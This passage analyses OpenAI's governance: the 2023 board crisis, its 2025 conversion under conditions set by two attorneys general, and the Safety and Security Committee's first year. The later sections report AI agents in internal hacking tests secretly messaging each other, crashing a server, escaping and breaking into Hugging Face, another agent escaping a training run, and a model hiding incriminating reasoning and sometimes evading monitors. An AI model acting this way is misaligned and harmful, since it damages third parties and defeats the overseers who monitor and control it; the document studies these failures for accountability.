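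However, Sutskever's memo was a weak basis for so drastic a step. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about what Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, thought about putting GPT-4 Turbo through an internal safety review. Sutskever had not asked Kwon about this, and testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said the experience had taught him the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

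### Why a complete legal power failed

The board had authority over OpenAI's companies and their property, but employees could resign whenever they liked, and California law generally prevents an employer from stopping them joining a competitor. Microsoft supplied the computers, and Altman had told an interviewer earlier in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off access to its servers. Much of Microsoft's investment reportedly consisted of computing credits, so OpenAI's largest backer was also its most critical supplier. Investors could also refuse to buy the employees' shares.

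Suppose an employee owned shares worth $2 million at the price of the planned sale. She could sell them if the directors agreed to the letter's demands, but they might be worth nothing if the directors refused and most of her colleagues left. With a job waiting at Microsoft, she risked very little by signing, whatever the directors decided. The letter was therefore poor evidence about whether Altman deserved to be dismissed, and Aprill and colleagues say it might have meant more if the staff had not stood to gain financially.

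Money was probably not the only motive. The directors had removed a popular chief executive and given the staff almost no explanation. Sutskever testified that he was not worried about losing his equity, and that he supported Altman's return because he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

The threat to leave would have worked even on directors who did not care about profit. In a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, as Sutskever remembered it, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The purple box gave her position some support, since the partnership had no obligation to make a profit.

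But a staff walkout would not have stopped the work, because the same researchers could have resumed it at Microsoft, an ordinary corporation with no charity controlling it and no cap on its investors' returns. A director who thought AI development too dangerous might well have preferred to keep them at OpenAI under a weakened board. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which destroying the company would serve the mission, but that this was not such a case.

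The events of November 2023 are only indirect evidence of what would have happened if the directors had halted training or a release, because they ordered neither. Delaying one model by three months would have threatened the value of the staff's shares much less than dismissing Altman did, and fewer people might have been ready to leave. An indefinite halt to training the company's best model would also have threatened that value and presumably met the same resistance. Keeping the Charter's promise would have met resistance too, because employees might have had to help a competitor while their own shares lost value.

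### Drift and the duties of a charity

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of listed companies to give up social commitments under market pressure. Suppose a buyer offers stockholders $10 a share more than the market price and plans to raise profits by polluting. One stockholder would give up $50 to prevent the pollution if the decision were hers alone. If she has one chance in a thousand of deciding the outcome, refusing the offer is worth only 5 cents to her, so she takes the $10. Directors who foresee such an offer may have the company pollute first to keep control.

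OpenAI faced no pressure from scattered public stockholders, so *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adapts the theory. It argues that OpenAI protected its board from investors but gave equity to the staff and suppliers it could not do without, which it calls "superstakeholders". Like stockholders, they want the company's value to rise, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing their labour or computers. On this view, becoming a public benefit corporation would not have helped, because OpenAI would still have depended on the same staff and suppliers.

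This account is better at explaining why the defences failed than at showing that OpenAI was drifting. The chapter concedes that it is partly speculation and that outsiders may never fully understand what happened. The staff letter is weak evidence of drift, because employees would have signed it whether they feared for their shares or simply trusted Altman. The changes that followed are better evidence. The new directors came mostly from technology companies and government, and by December 2024 OpenAI was planning to turn its business into a PBC.

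The chapter considers paying staff extra shares when the company meets safety targets, but notes that somebody has to measure safety and that boards may drift from the mission too. Such awards usually run for about three years, so they give a researcher little reason to worry about a danger ten years away. A company could also borrow money on terms that penalise abandoning the mission, and use it to pay staff in cash. One form of this, "flexible low yield paper", is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. Few lenders would accept those terms on the scale an AI developer needs. The chapter ends by advising citizens who take the danger seriously not to rely on private arrangements to address it.

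Aprill and colleagues instead start their analysis from the charity. They find the structure carefully designed, in some respects more carefully than tax law required, but say it was useless unless the directors did their duty. If the directors believed Altman was obstructing their supervision, dismissing him was a responsible use of their power. In their view, the problem was that Altman had gained so much influence inside the company and in Silicon Valley that he seemed to be in charge of the board.

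They were pessimistic about what would follow, because regulators had small budgets and the departed directors were unlikely to sue. They were partly wrong about the regulators, since two attorneys general later set conditions for OpenAI's conversion. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, are more sceptical of letting self-appointed guardians override investors at all.

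### The case that the board was at fault

A competing view is that the structure was sound but the directors used it badly. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-profit LLCs* argues that the charity did what it was supposed to do when it concluded that its company had strayed from the mission, but did not anticipate how much power employees would have by threatening to leave. It predicts that charities will continue to control companies successfully in other fields. Sutskever's testimony supports the criticism of the directors, since he called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters".

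Without a new charter, the directors could have checked the memo's claims with the people it described and found a successor willing to defend the decision. They could also have given the staff at least one concrete example of what Altman had done. They could also have waited until the share sale had closed, when many employees would have had less money at stake.

The need for secrecy explains some of the poor preparation. Sutskever kept the memo secret because he thought Altman would defeat the plan if he learned of it, and Altman would probably have found out about a thorough inquiry. The directors were part-time and depended on the chief executive's staff for information, so they could not easily investigate him without his knowledge. An independent investigator who reported to the board and had a right to see any record would have eased that problem.

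Better preparation would probably have won over some of the staff, perhaps enough. Microsoft could still have hired the rest, and a long dispute would still have affected the value of employees' shares. The directors' mistakes seem the best explanation of how quickly they lost. But the 2019 structure gave them no control over the people and computers they needed, so even a well-prepared board would have had to persuade both the staff and Microsoft to stay.

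## OpenAI's conversion and the conditions set by two attorneys general

Within a year of Sam Altman's return as chief executive, OpenAI was planning to take its business out of the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. In October the business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in exchange for written conditions, one of which preserves a Foundation committee's power to halt the release of a model.

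### From the first plan to the second

Much of the pressure to convert came from investors. In late 2024 they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company became a more ordinary business without profit caps (The Conversation, *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*). OpenAI reportedly had two years to do this (Engadget, *Labor and nonprofit coalition calls on California AG to stop OpenAI*). News of Altman's plan to end the nonprofit board's control had broken in September 2024 (Transformer, *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*).

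Under the proposal OpenAI published on 27 December 2024, a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would own shares but have no more power than any other minority stockholder. Press reports put its stake at about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) converts to between 9 and 19 per cent of the company, depending on the valuation.

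OpenAI argued that a successful business would leave the nonprofit well funded and better placed to pursue its mission. It wanted to raise more money, and the caps limited the returns it could offer investors. This is a reasonable argument for removing the caps but a poor one for removing the nonprofit's control. OpenAI converted with the nonprofit still in charge, and within about two months the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank had finalised a $41 billion investment. Investors may have accepted the nonprofit's control because they expected it to interfere very little.

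Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opposed the first plan, pointing out that OpenAI's legal purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which is different from building AGI. It argued that the nonprofit's control protected that purpose from market forces, so directors who gave up control would breach their duty to the public. A coalition that included the California Teamsters, a labour group, petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to stop the conversion. Meta, a competitor, wrote to him that the plan would "flout the law".

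On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control and become a large shareholder. The business would still become a public benefit corporation. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) complained in a letter to Bonta's office that a petition from civic leaders contained "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus, and cited the new plan in its defence.

Not For Private Gain replied to the new plan that "control" was not enough. Directors would lose their duty to put the mission first unless the company's certificate of incorporation imposed one, and OpenAI had not settled whether the nonprofit could dismiss them. The final terms address both points. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* went further and asked the two officials to reject a plan that gave the nonprofit a $100 billion stake, because in its view the whole organization had clearly functioned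 as a for-profit business since at least November 2023.

### Why two states could set conditions

Directors of a charity cannot freely give away what it owns, and control of OpenAI's business was probably the most valuable thing the nonprofit had. If the directors gave up that control for too little, or for a purpose outside the charter, an attorney general could take them to court.

Delaware had this power because OpenAI incorporated there in December 2015. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, before OpenAI had published its plan. She hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company.

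California's claim to oversee OpenAI rested on where OpenAI operates. The state's charity statute covers nonprofits formed elsewhere that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI (2017) had registered there as a charity. San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust* argued that OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in California, had its main office there and had little connection to Delaware.

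The two attorneys general had leverage even if they weren't sure of winning a lawsuit. A case might have run past the investors' deadline, and it would have left ownership in question at a company that hoped to sell shares to the public. They also had far more leverage before the conversion than they would have had after it, because the first plan would have removed the charity from the business and ended almost all of their authority over the business.

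OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction on 10 and 13 October 2025. It signed the 28-clause *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the California Attorney General's Office on 27 October and completed the transaction the next day. Delaware's Statement of No Objection imposes nearly the same conditions, and Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions across the two documents.

### Safety decisions and the mission

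Critics regard a rule in Clause 8 as one of the most important concessions. It requires the directors of OpenAI Group to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. On all other issues, the directors still do the vague balancing of interests that Delaware law normally requires at a public benefit corporation.

According to Not For Private Gain, the rule is in the public benefit article of the company's certificate of incorporation. This gives it some protection, because clause 7 requires the Foundation's written approval for any change to that article.

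It has two weak points. First, nobody outside OpenAI knows which decisions count as safety and security issues. Anything the Safety and Security Committee decides counts, but lobbying against a safety law apparently does not, which critics regret. A decision to move computing power from safety research to a new product might or might not count.

The mission also leaves a lot to judgement. A director who sincerely thinks a risky model will cure more people than it endangers can vote to release it without giving any weight to profit, and the rule allows this even if the director is too optimistic.

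The Conversation's article reported that OpenAI's tax filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely" from its description of the mission. The omission is a worrying signal about priorities, but it probably did not change the directors' duty. Clause 3 ties the mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax return, and Jennings's office describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI.

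### What the committee can halt

Clauses 9 to 11 keep the Safety and Security Committee under the Foundation's board. The committee can order OpenAI to reduce a risk, if necessary by stopping a model's release, and it can do so even when the model passes the company's own risk thresholds. By May 2026 the committee had formally requested two delays, according to testimony by its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter.

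The committee can therefore clearly block a release, but whether it can stop training is unclear. It oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is supposed to give it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. Starting a dangerous training run looks like such an action. However, the strongest committee measure that clause 11 names is halting a release, and OpenAI could argue that stopping a run goes further. For the same reason, it is uncertain whether the committee can withdraw a model that customers already use.

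Two documents could settle this: the contract and a September 2024 resolution in which the nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI has published neither, although the attorney general is entitled to see the contract and any material amendment to it.

The uncertainty matters because a right to block releases would not have prevented an incident in July 2026. While OpenAI was testing unreleased models, its AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

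The committee also depends on the information it receives. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and he receives all the safety information that the board receives. This right won't give him a bad test result that staff never send to the board. Clause 13 separately requires OpenAI Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, models and research it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This is much better access than any stockholder has under Delaware law, but it is useful only if the Foundation has people with time to use it.

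The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making a material change to the committee's authority. Clause 11 sets no minimum notice period and does not require his consent, so the Foundation's board could narrow the committee's power as long as it could defend the change as serving the mission.

### Class N shares and the removal of directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. While it holds them, only the Foundation's board can appoint the company's directors. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to do any of the following:

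- amend its governance guidelines or the article stating its mission;
- sell itself or its material assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or most kinds of new stock that would vote on directors;
- amend its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

The Foundation's board alone decides whether to give up the Class N shares. The memorandum does not forbid it to do so.

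The Foundation alone can appoint directors, but it is not the only body that can remove them. Not For Private Gain cites Article V, paragraph 3 of the company's certificate of incorporation, under which stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The memorandum is consistent with this, since it gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not describe its power to remove them that way. OpenAI says the Foundation can replace directors at any time, which could give the impression that nobody else can remove them.

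The stockholders' power to remove directors is hard to use. The Foundation owned 26 per cent of the common stock at closing. If every share carries one vote on removal, holders of about 90 per cent of the remaining stock would have to vote together to remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep. If new share issues reduced the Foundation's holding to 15 per cent, that figure would fall to about 78 per cent. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement, so investors could use removals to harass a cautious board but not to install a board of their own.

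Dismissing the chief executive, as the board did in November 2023, would also be harder now. Shopifreaks, citing testimony by David Schizer, a law professor and expert witness for Elon Musk, reports that bylaws from October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors. With seven such directors, that means five votes instead of the four needed for a simple majority. The Foundation could get around the rule by replacing directors first, but that would give the chief executive warning.

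### Two boards with mostly the same members

When OpenAI converted, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the board of OpenAI Group. Clause 14 required that, within a year, at least one more director serve only on the Foundation's board. The appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026 met this condition about six weeks early, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the company's first year under the agreement. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors then still sat on the company's board, so they could outvote the other two on whether to replace that board, even if it was reckless.

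On safety questions, a person who sits on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group has the same legal duty on each, because directors must consider only the mission. The conflict is sharper on other questions, since a director who helped plan a stock-market listing for OpenAI Group may also have to decide whether the Foundation should dismiss some of the people who planned it.

The attorneys general dealt with this mainly through training. Directors who sit on both boards must take an annual course on their duties, taught by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. A majority of the company's directors must also be independent of management and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides which directors qualify as independent.

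### Notice, meetings and reports

The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control of the company, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The 21 days begin only when the notice contains all the material facts. Bonta can hire experts to review the transaction at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto these changes, so in effect he has three weeks to decide whether to go to court. The list does not include repealing the rule that only the mission governs safety decisions, although he could argue that a repeal amounts to changing the mission.

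Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet his office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. That goes further than Delaware's statute, which requires a public benefit corporation to report only every two years, and only to its stockholders.

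Several other clauses have less bearing on who can halt OpenAI's work. OpenAI must keep its headquarters in California, continue to reduce risks to teenagers and publish its Charter. The Charter still contains the promise to stop competing with a safer project that is close to AGI, but OpenAI did not put that promise in the company's certificate, where it would have bound the company.

### Microsoft's revised rights

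OpenAI renegotiated its agreement with Microsoft at the same time. Microsoft will reportedly keep receiving roughly 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue until a verified declaration that OpenAI has built AGI, according to Transformer. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computers, and it has no rights to OpenAI's hardware products. OpenAI committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services.

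Microsoft's control over OpenAI's computing power was one reason the board lost in 2023. OpenAI can now buy computing power elsewhere more freely, which should make it less vulnerable to any one supplier, though its $250 billion commitment still ties it closely to Microsoft.

The change in Microsoft's rights to the technology, however, weakens the nonprofit's control. Under the old agreement, Microsoft's rights excluded AGI, which OpenAI had reserved for the nonprofit to govern. The nonprofit could in principle have decided never to sell it. Not For Private Gain reports that this exclusion is gone. The committee's approval right covers actions by OpenAI Group, so it might be able to stop the company from giving Microsoft a dangerous model, but it has no obvious power over what Microsoft does with technology it already has.

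### Who can enforce the terms

California can take a breach of the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, where both sides agreed to settle disputes. The memorandum does not specify a fine or any other remedy. A judge could presumably order the Foundation to keep a promise, such as publishing a report or appointing a director. Damages would make little sense, since the harm from a missed safety review is hard to measure in money.

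The only parties to the agreement are the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, so a member of the public who thinks OpenAI has broken it can only complain to one of them. OpenAI Group is not a separate party. Where a clause describes what the company will do, the Foundation must make sure the company does it. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, but a future attorney general with less interest in AI could give that consent or fail to enforce the agreement.

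Bonta also reserved all his rights, and his decision not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. If OpenAI had misled him, he could presumably challenge the conversion itself. A court would be reluctant to undo it, because investors have since bought tens of billions of dollars of stock.

The Foundation can sue to enforce other terms, either as a stockholder protecting its Class N rights or under its contract with the company if the company ignores the committee. But a majority of its directors would have to approve a suit against a company they also run, so an attorney general is the more plausible enforcer. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". Under ordinary charity law, both attorneys general can sue Foundation directors who let a dangerous release through for commercial reasons. They would need evidence of those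 reasons, which is why Not For Private Gain wants the committee to record its reasoning at the time of each decision.

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants. He brought the case under California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, which can also apply to companies that no charity controls. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he had singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had published detailed reports on the incident.

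The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. If so, Bonta did not get the records he needed from the regular meetings. The memorandum promises him "timely information" about operations, but his explicit right to request and promptly receive material covers only the transactions on the 21-day list.

### The three structures compared

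Most of the entries below follow Not For Private Gain's comparison. The old structure is the one that failed in practice in 2023.

| | Old structure (2019–2025) | First proposal (December 2024) | Final terms (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in safety decisions | Mission before profit | Balance mission and profit, at best | Mission only |
| Duty in other decisions | Mission before profit | Balance, at best | Balance |
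| Who runs the business | Nonprofit's board | Company's board | Company's board |
| Who chooses the company's directors | No separate company board | Stockholders | Foundation |
| Who outside the company's management can block a release | Nonprofit's board | Nobody | Foundation's committee |
| What an attorney general supervises | The charity, including its management of the business | The charity's philanthropy | The Foundation's use of its powers, and the 20 conditions |
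| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profit above the caps | About 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a warrant for more shares |

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model that would earn $5 billion a year. The model falls within the company's formal risk thresholds, but most directors think it would give too much help to people planning cyberattacks. Investors want the company to release it.

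Under the old structure, a majority of the nonprofit's board could refuse to release a model, stop its training or withdraw it from sale. Investors could not vote the directors out, but opposition from staff and Microsoft could still constrain them, as it had earlier directors.

Under the first proposal, the company's directors could also refuse to release the model. The lenient balancing rule would protect them if stockholders sued, but it would equally protect them if they gave in and released it. Stockholders could replace them at the next election with directors more willing to release it. The nonprofit could only vote its minority stake, and the attorneys general would have no charity law to apply.

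Under the final terms, the directors must not consider the $5 billion when deciding whether to release the model. If they approve the release anyway, the committee can block it, even though the model passed the thresholds. Investors could then try to remove up to a third of the company's directors in a year, but they would have no power over the committee. The committee is still vulnerable to the Foundation's board, a majority of which could change its authority after notifying California. If the committee allowed the release because of the money, an attorney general could sue, though probably only after the release.

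If the directors had spotted the danger halfway through training, the result would be less certain. The nonprofit's board could have ended the run under the old structure, and the company's board still can under the final terms, but the committee might have to argue about what an unpublished contract means.

### Whether the attorneys general should have objected

Jennings said her review aimed to put the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, keep the nonprofit in control, and make sure it got a fair deal in both money and access to technology. Bonta said he had secured concessions that would keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritize safety, as well as a commitment that OpenAI would stay in California (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). The two attorneys general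 did well compared with the first proposal, and even Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement.

The public lost out compared with the old structure, because the nonprofit now holds only specific powers over the business instead of running it, and it gave up its claim to all profits above the caps. Critics still consider the conversion contrary to the charity's mission. An attorney general who sued and won could have preserved the stronger legal control of the old structure.

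That control had proved fragile, though, and an attorney general could have enforced it only by proving that directors had breached a broad duty, which is much harder than proving a missed deadline or an unpublished report. Not For Private Gain concedes that the attorneys general may supervise OpenAI more in practice than before, because they now have specific terms to enforce and regular meetings to attend. Winning would also have put the charity at financial risk, since the $6.6 billion could have become debt and later investors might have gone elsewhere.

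The Foundation stands to gain financially if the company grows. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at closing, and it will receive significant additional shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Critics worry that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. Directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when making safety decisions, and the Foundation is now one of the largest stockholders. A director could still argue that the Foundation's wealth is different because the Foundation would spend it on the mission.

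## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in its first year

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, gave the clearest public account of how it uses its power when he testified on 12 May 2026. He said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had also held models up on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) cites the trial transcript for these answers, and Field and Lopatto (2026) reported the two formal requests in their trial coverage.

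The committee has therefore slowed some launches, but as of September 2026 OpenAI had not disclosed when or why. Kolter's words could describe a two-day wait for a missing test result or a three-month refusal over a serious danger. The delays may also predate the October 2025 conversion, because the committee already existed under the old structure. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or only that the requests were easy to meet.

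The committee may affect releases more often through informal delays than by ordering a halt. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and the committee oversees those decisions. A question from the committee just before launch can delay a model, but only if the model reaches the committee.

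### The decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities on its own computers when AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The incident did not involve a release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that only OpenAI staff could use was mainly responsible, and the models in the tests had reduced safeguards.

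The warning signs began two months earlier, on 12 May, when agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart started exchanging messages on an improvised board. Not For Private Gain reports that a team noticed this in May but did not understand its significance. On 27 June, staff investigating suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required".

On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, erasing the message board as a side effect, and resumed the tests on 7 July. Within days the agents found another way to communicate. About 700 of some 1,200 agents then took part in the attack, stealing Hugging Face's internal credentials and copying private code.

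Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. They said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July.

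OpenAI staff could have stopped the tests on 27 June or declined to restart them on 7 July. The June decision is easier to excuse, because the tests were designed to make models attempt hacking, and staff who stopped every test with odd behaviour would learn little. By the time they restarted the tests in July, the agents had already brought down a server. OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, on these evaluations. It later said it had focused monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs, which it had considered the riskiest work.

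Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation in September, called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once researchers knew what the agents were doing. He also complained that the company's report redacted important details, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Not For Private Gain says it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. The committee's first publicly known role came after the attack. OpenAI (2026) announced a review with outside advisers and "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee", and a spokesperson repeated this in Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). If the committee had known about the message board or the crashed server, it was overseeing a review of events in which it had played a part. Otherwise, the review needed to explain why nobody had told it.

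The attorneys general's conditions helped little here because their mission-only rule for safety decisions binds directors, and the people who let the tests continue seem to have been employees. The committee oversees safety practices in model development, so it could have asked whether the monitors covered the most dangerous tests. That would have required someone with the time and knowledge to ask, but not the power to order a halt.

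### Who ordered the training pauses

The strongest halts OpenAI is known to have made in 2026 were to training and testing. Immediately after the incident, it stopped its most advanced models from working in research clusters on tasks where they could run code or reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). That run restarted on 28 August.

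OpenAI says the new security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. In the August announcement, it says only that "we" slowed down and does not mention the committee. Management presumably ordered the pauses, because it runs the training. The committee may have demanded them, approved them or only heard about them afterwards.

Who decided to pause training matters most when it is time to resume. Managers who pause voluntarily can also decide that their new safeguards are good enough to start again. If the committee had imposed the pause, people with a duty only to the mission would have had to agree to the restart. OpenAI restarted its largest run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but it did not say in its announcement of the restart who checked them.

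Under the August post, some staff also have a standing instruction to stop work. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI aims to alert the safety, security and research teams within 30 minutes. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so a dangerous run should stop within about an hour.

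California alleges in a complaint that on 20 September an OpenAI agent escaped during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in, IBTimes UK reports. No court has tested the allegation. If it is accurate, the run continued for about twice as long as the August rule allows.

The Press Trust of India reported in September that OpenAI had stopped the affected run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. This halt was broader than the August one and went well beyond blocking a release, the strongest measure the conditions clearly allow the committee to order.

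### Astra's release and the shelved successor

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. OpenAI said on 7 August that Astra might have reached this level, confirmed it on 1 September and released the model two days later.

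As conditions of the release, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work at first, and an automatic monitor could stop tasks that looked unauthorised. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help in a test, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the July incident, Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56 per cent of runs instead of solving its task, while Astra did so in none.

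The limits had drawbacks for safety as well as revenue. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to repair their own weaknesses. A committee considering whether to delay such a model has to weigh the attacks this would prevent against the defensive work it would hold up.

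OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. These results came mostly from tests that pushed the model to misbehave, and OpenAI still considered it better behaved overall. But the monitors exist to catch misbehaviour when it does happen, so by releasing Astra, OpenAI accepted weaker monitoring in return for a better-behaved model.

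The committee exists to make that kind of judgement. Kolter's mention of a "final review" suggests that it reviewed Astra before launch. OpenAI's posts of 1 and 3 September do not mention the committee, so they do not show whether it required any of the conditions or asked for more time.

GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor, did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI was shelving the model's October release. The committee can halt releases, so it could have ordered this one stopped. If it did, this may be the most important use of its power so far. If management decided alone, that is good evidence that management will hold back a product, but not evidence of what happens when the committee wants a halt and management doesn't.

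### Two frameworks

When Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had no specific safeguards for Critical models, because OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain found in early September that OpenAI had not done so. The framework dated from April 2025, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. Because it predated the conversion, it did not include the committee's power to require safeguards or stop a release.

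OpenAI promised a revision in its August post but meanwhile designed Astra's safeguards as it went along. Its engineers knew far more about Astra by then than anyone could have known in April 2025, so the safeguards may be sound. But a company that writes the rules when a model is nearly ready has a reason to write rules the model can pass. The committee could have required OpenAI to finish the revision before releasing Astra.

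In May 2026 OpenAI also published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with the California law SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice. California can penalise OpenAI for violating this framework. Not For Private Gain considers it a weaker version of the older framework, and the comparison below follows that interpretation.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
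|---|---|---|
| When a model reaches a Critical level | Stop further development | No such promise |
| Outside experts | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and tests of safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges threats, capability levels and safeguards | No such responsibility |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

The last row matters most for the July incident, because an internal model was its main cause. The first row needs some qualification, because the Preparedness Framework also says that OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risks while it develops a Critical model. This suggests that work can continue once those safeguards are in place, and OpenAI acted on that view when it restarted its largest run.

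The newer document is broader in one respect, because it sets risk levels for harmful manipulation and loss of control. The older framework's Critical rule concerns biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI research. But the promises that would have restrained OpenAI most in 2026 are in the older framework, which has no statutory penalties of its own.

### Part-time overseers

Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field (2026). The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to helping them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and had no chief executive in early September.

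Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, answered for OpenAI. He testified that AI research and safety were the company's job, and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". This makes some sense, because safety researchers need to work with the models, and a second research department at the Foundation would be wasteful. The Foundation can also call on the company's staff.

Oversight is a different job from research, though. The committee has no staff of its own, so it has to rely on people whose managers may want a launch under review to go ahead. Two or three full-time employees who read every serious incident report might have brought the June warning to the committee. Their team would cost a tiny fraction of the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in a year.

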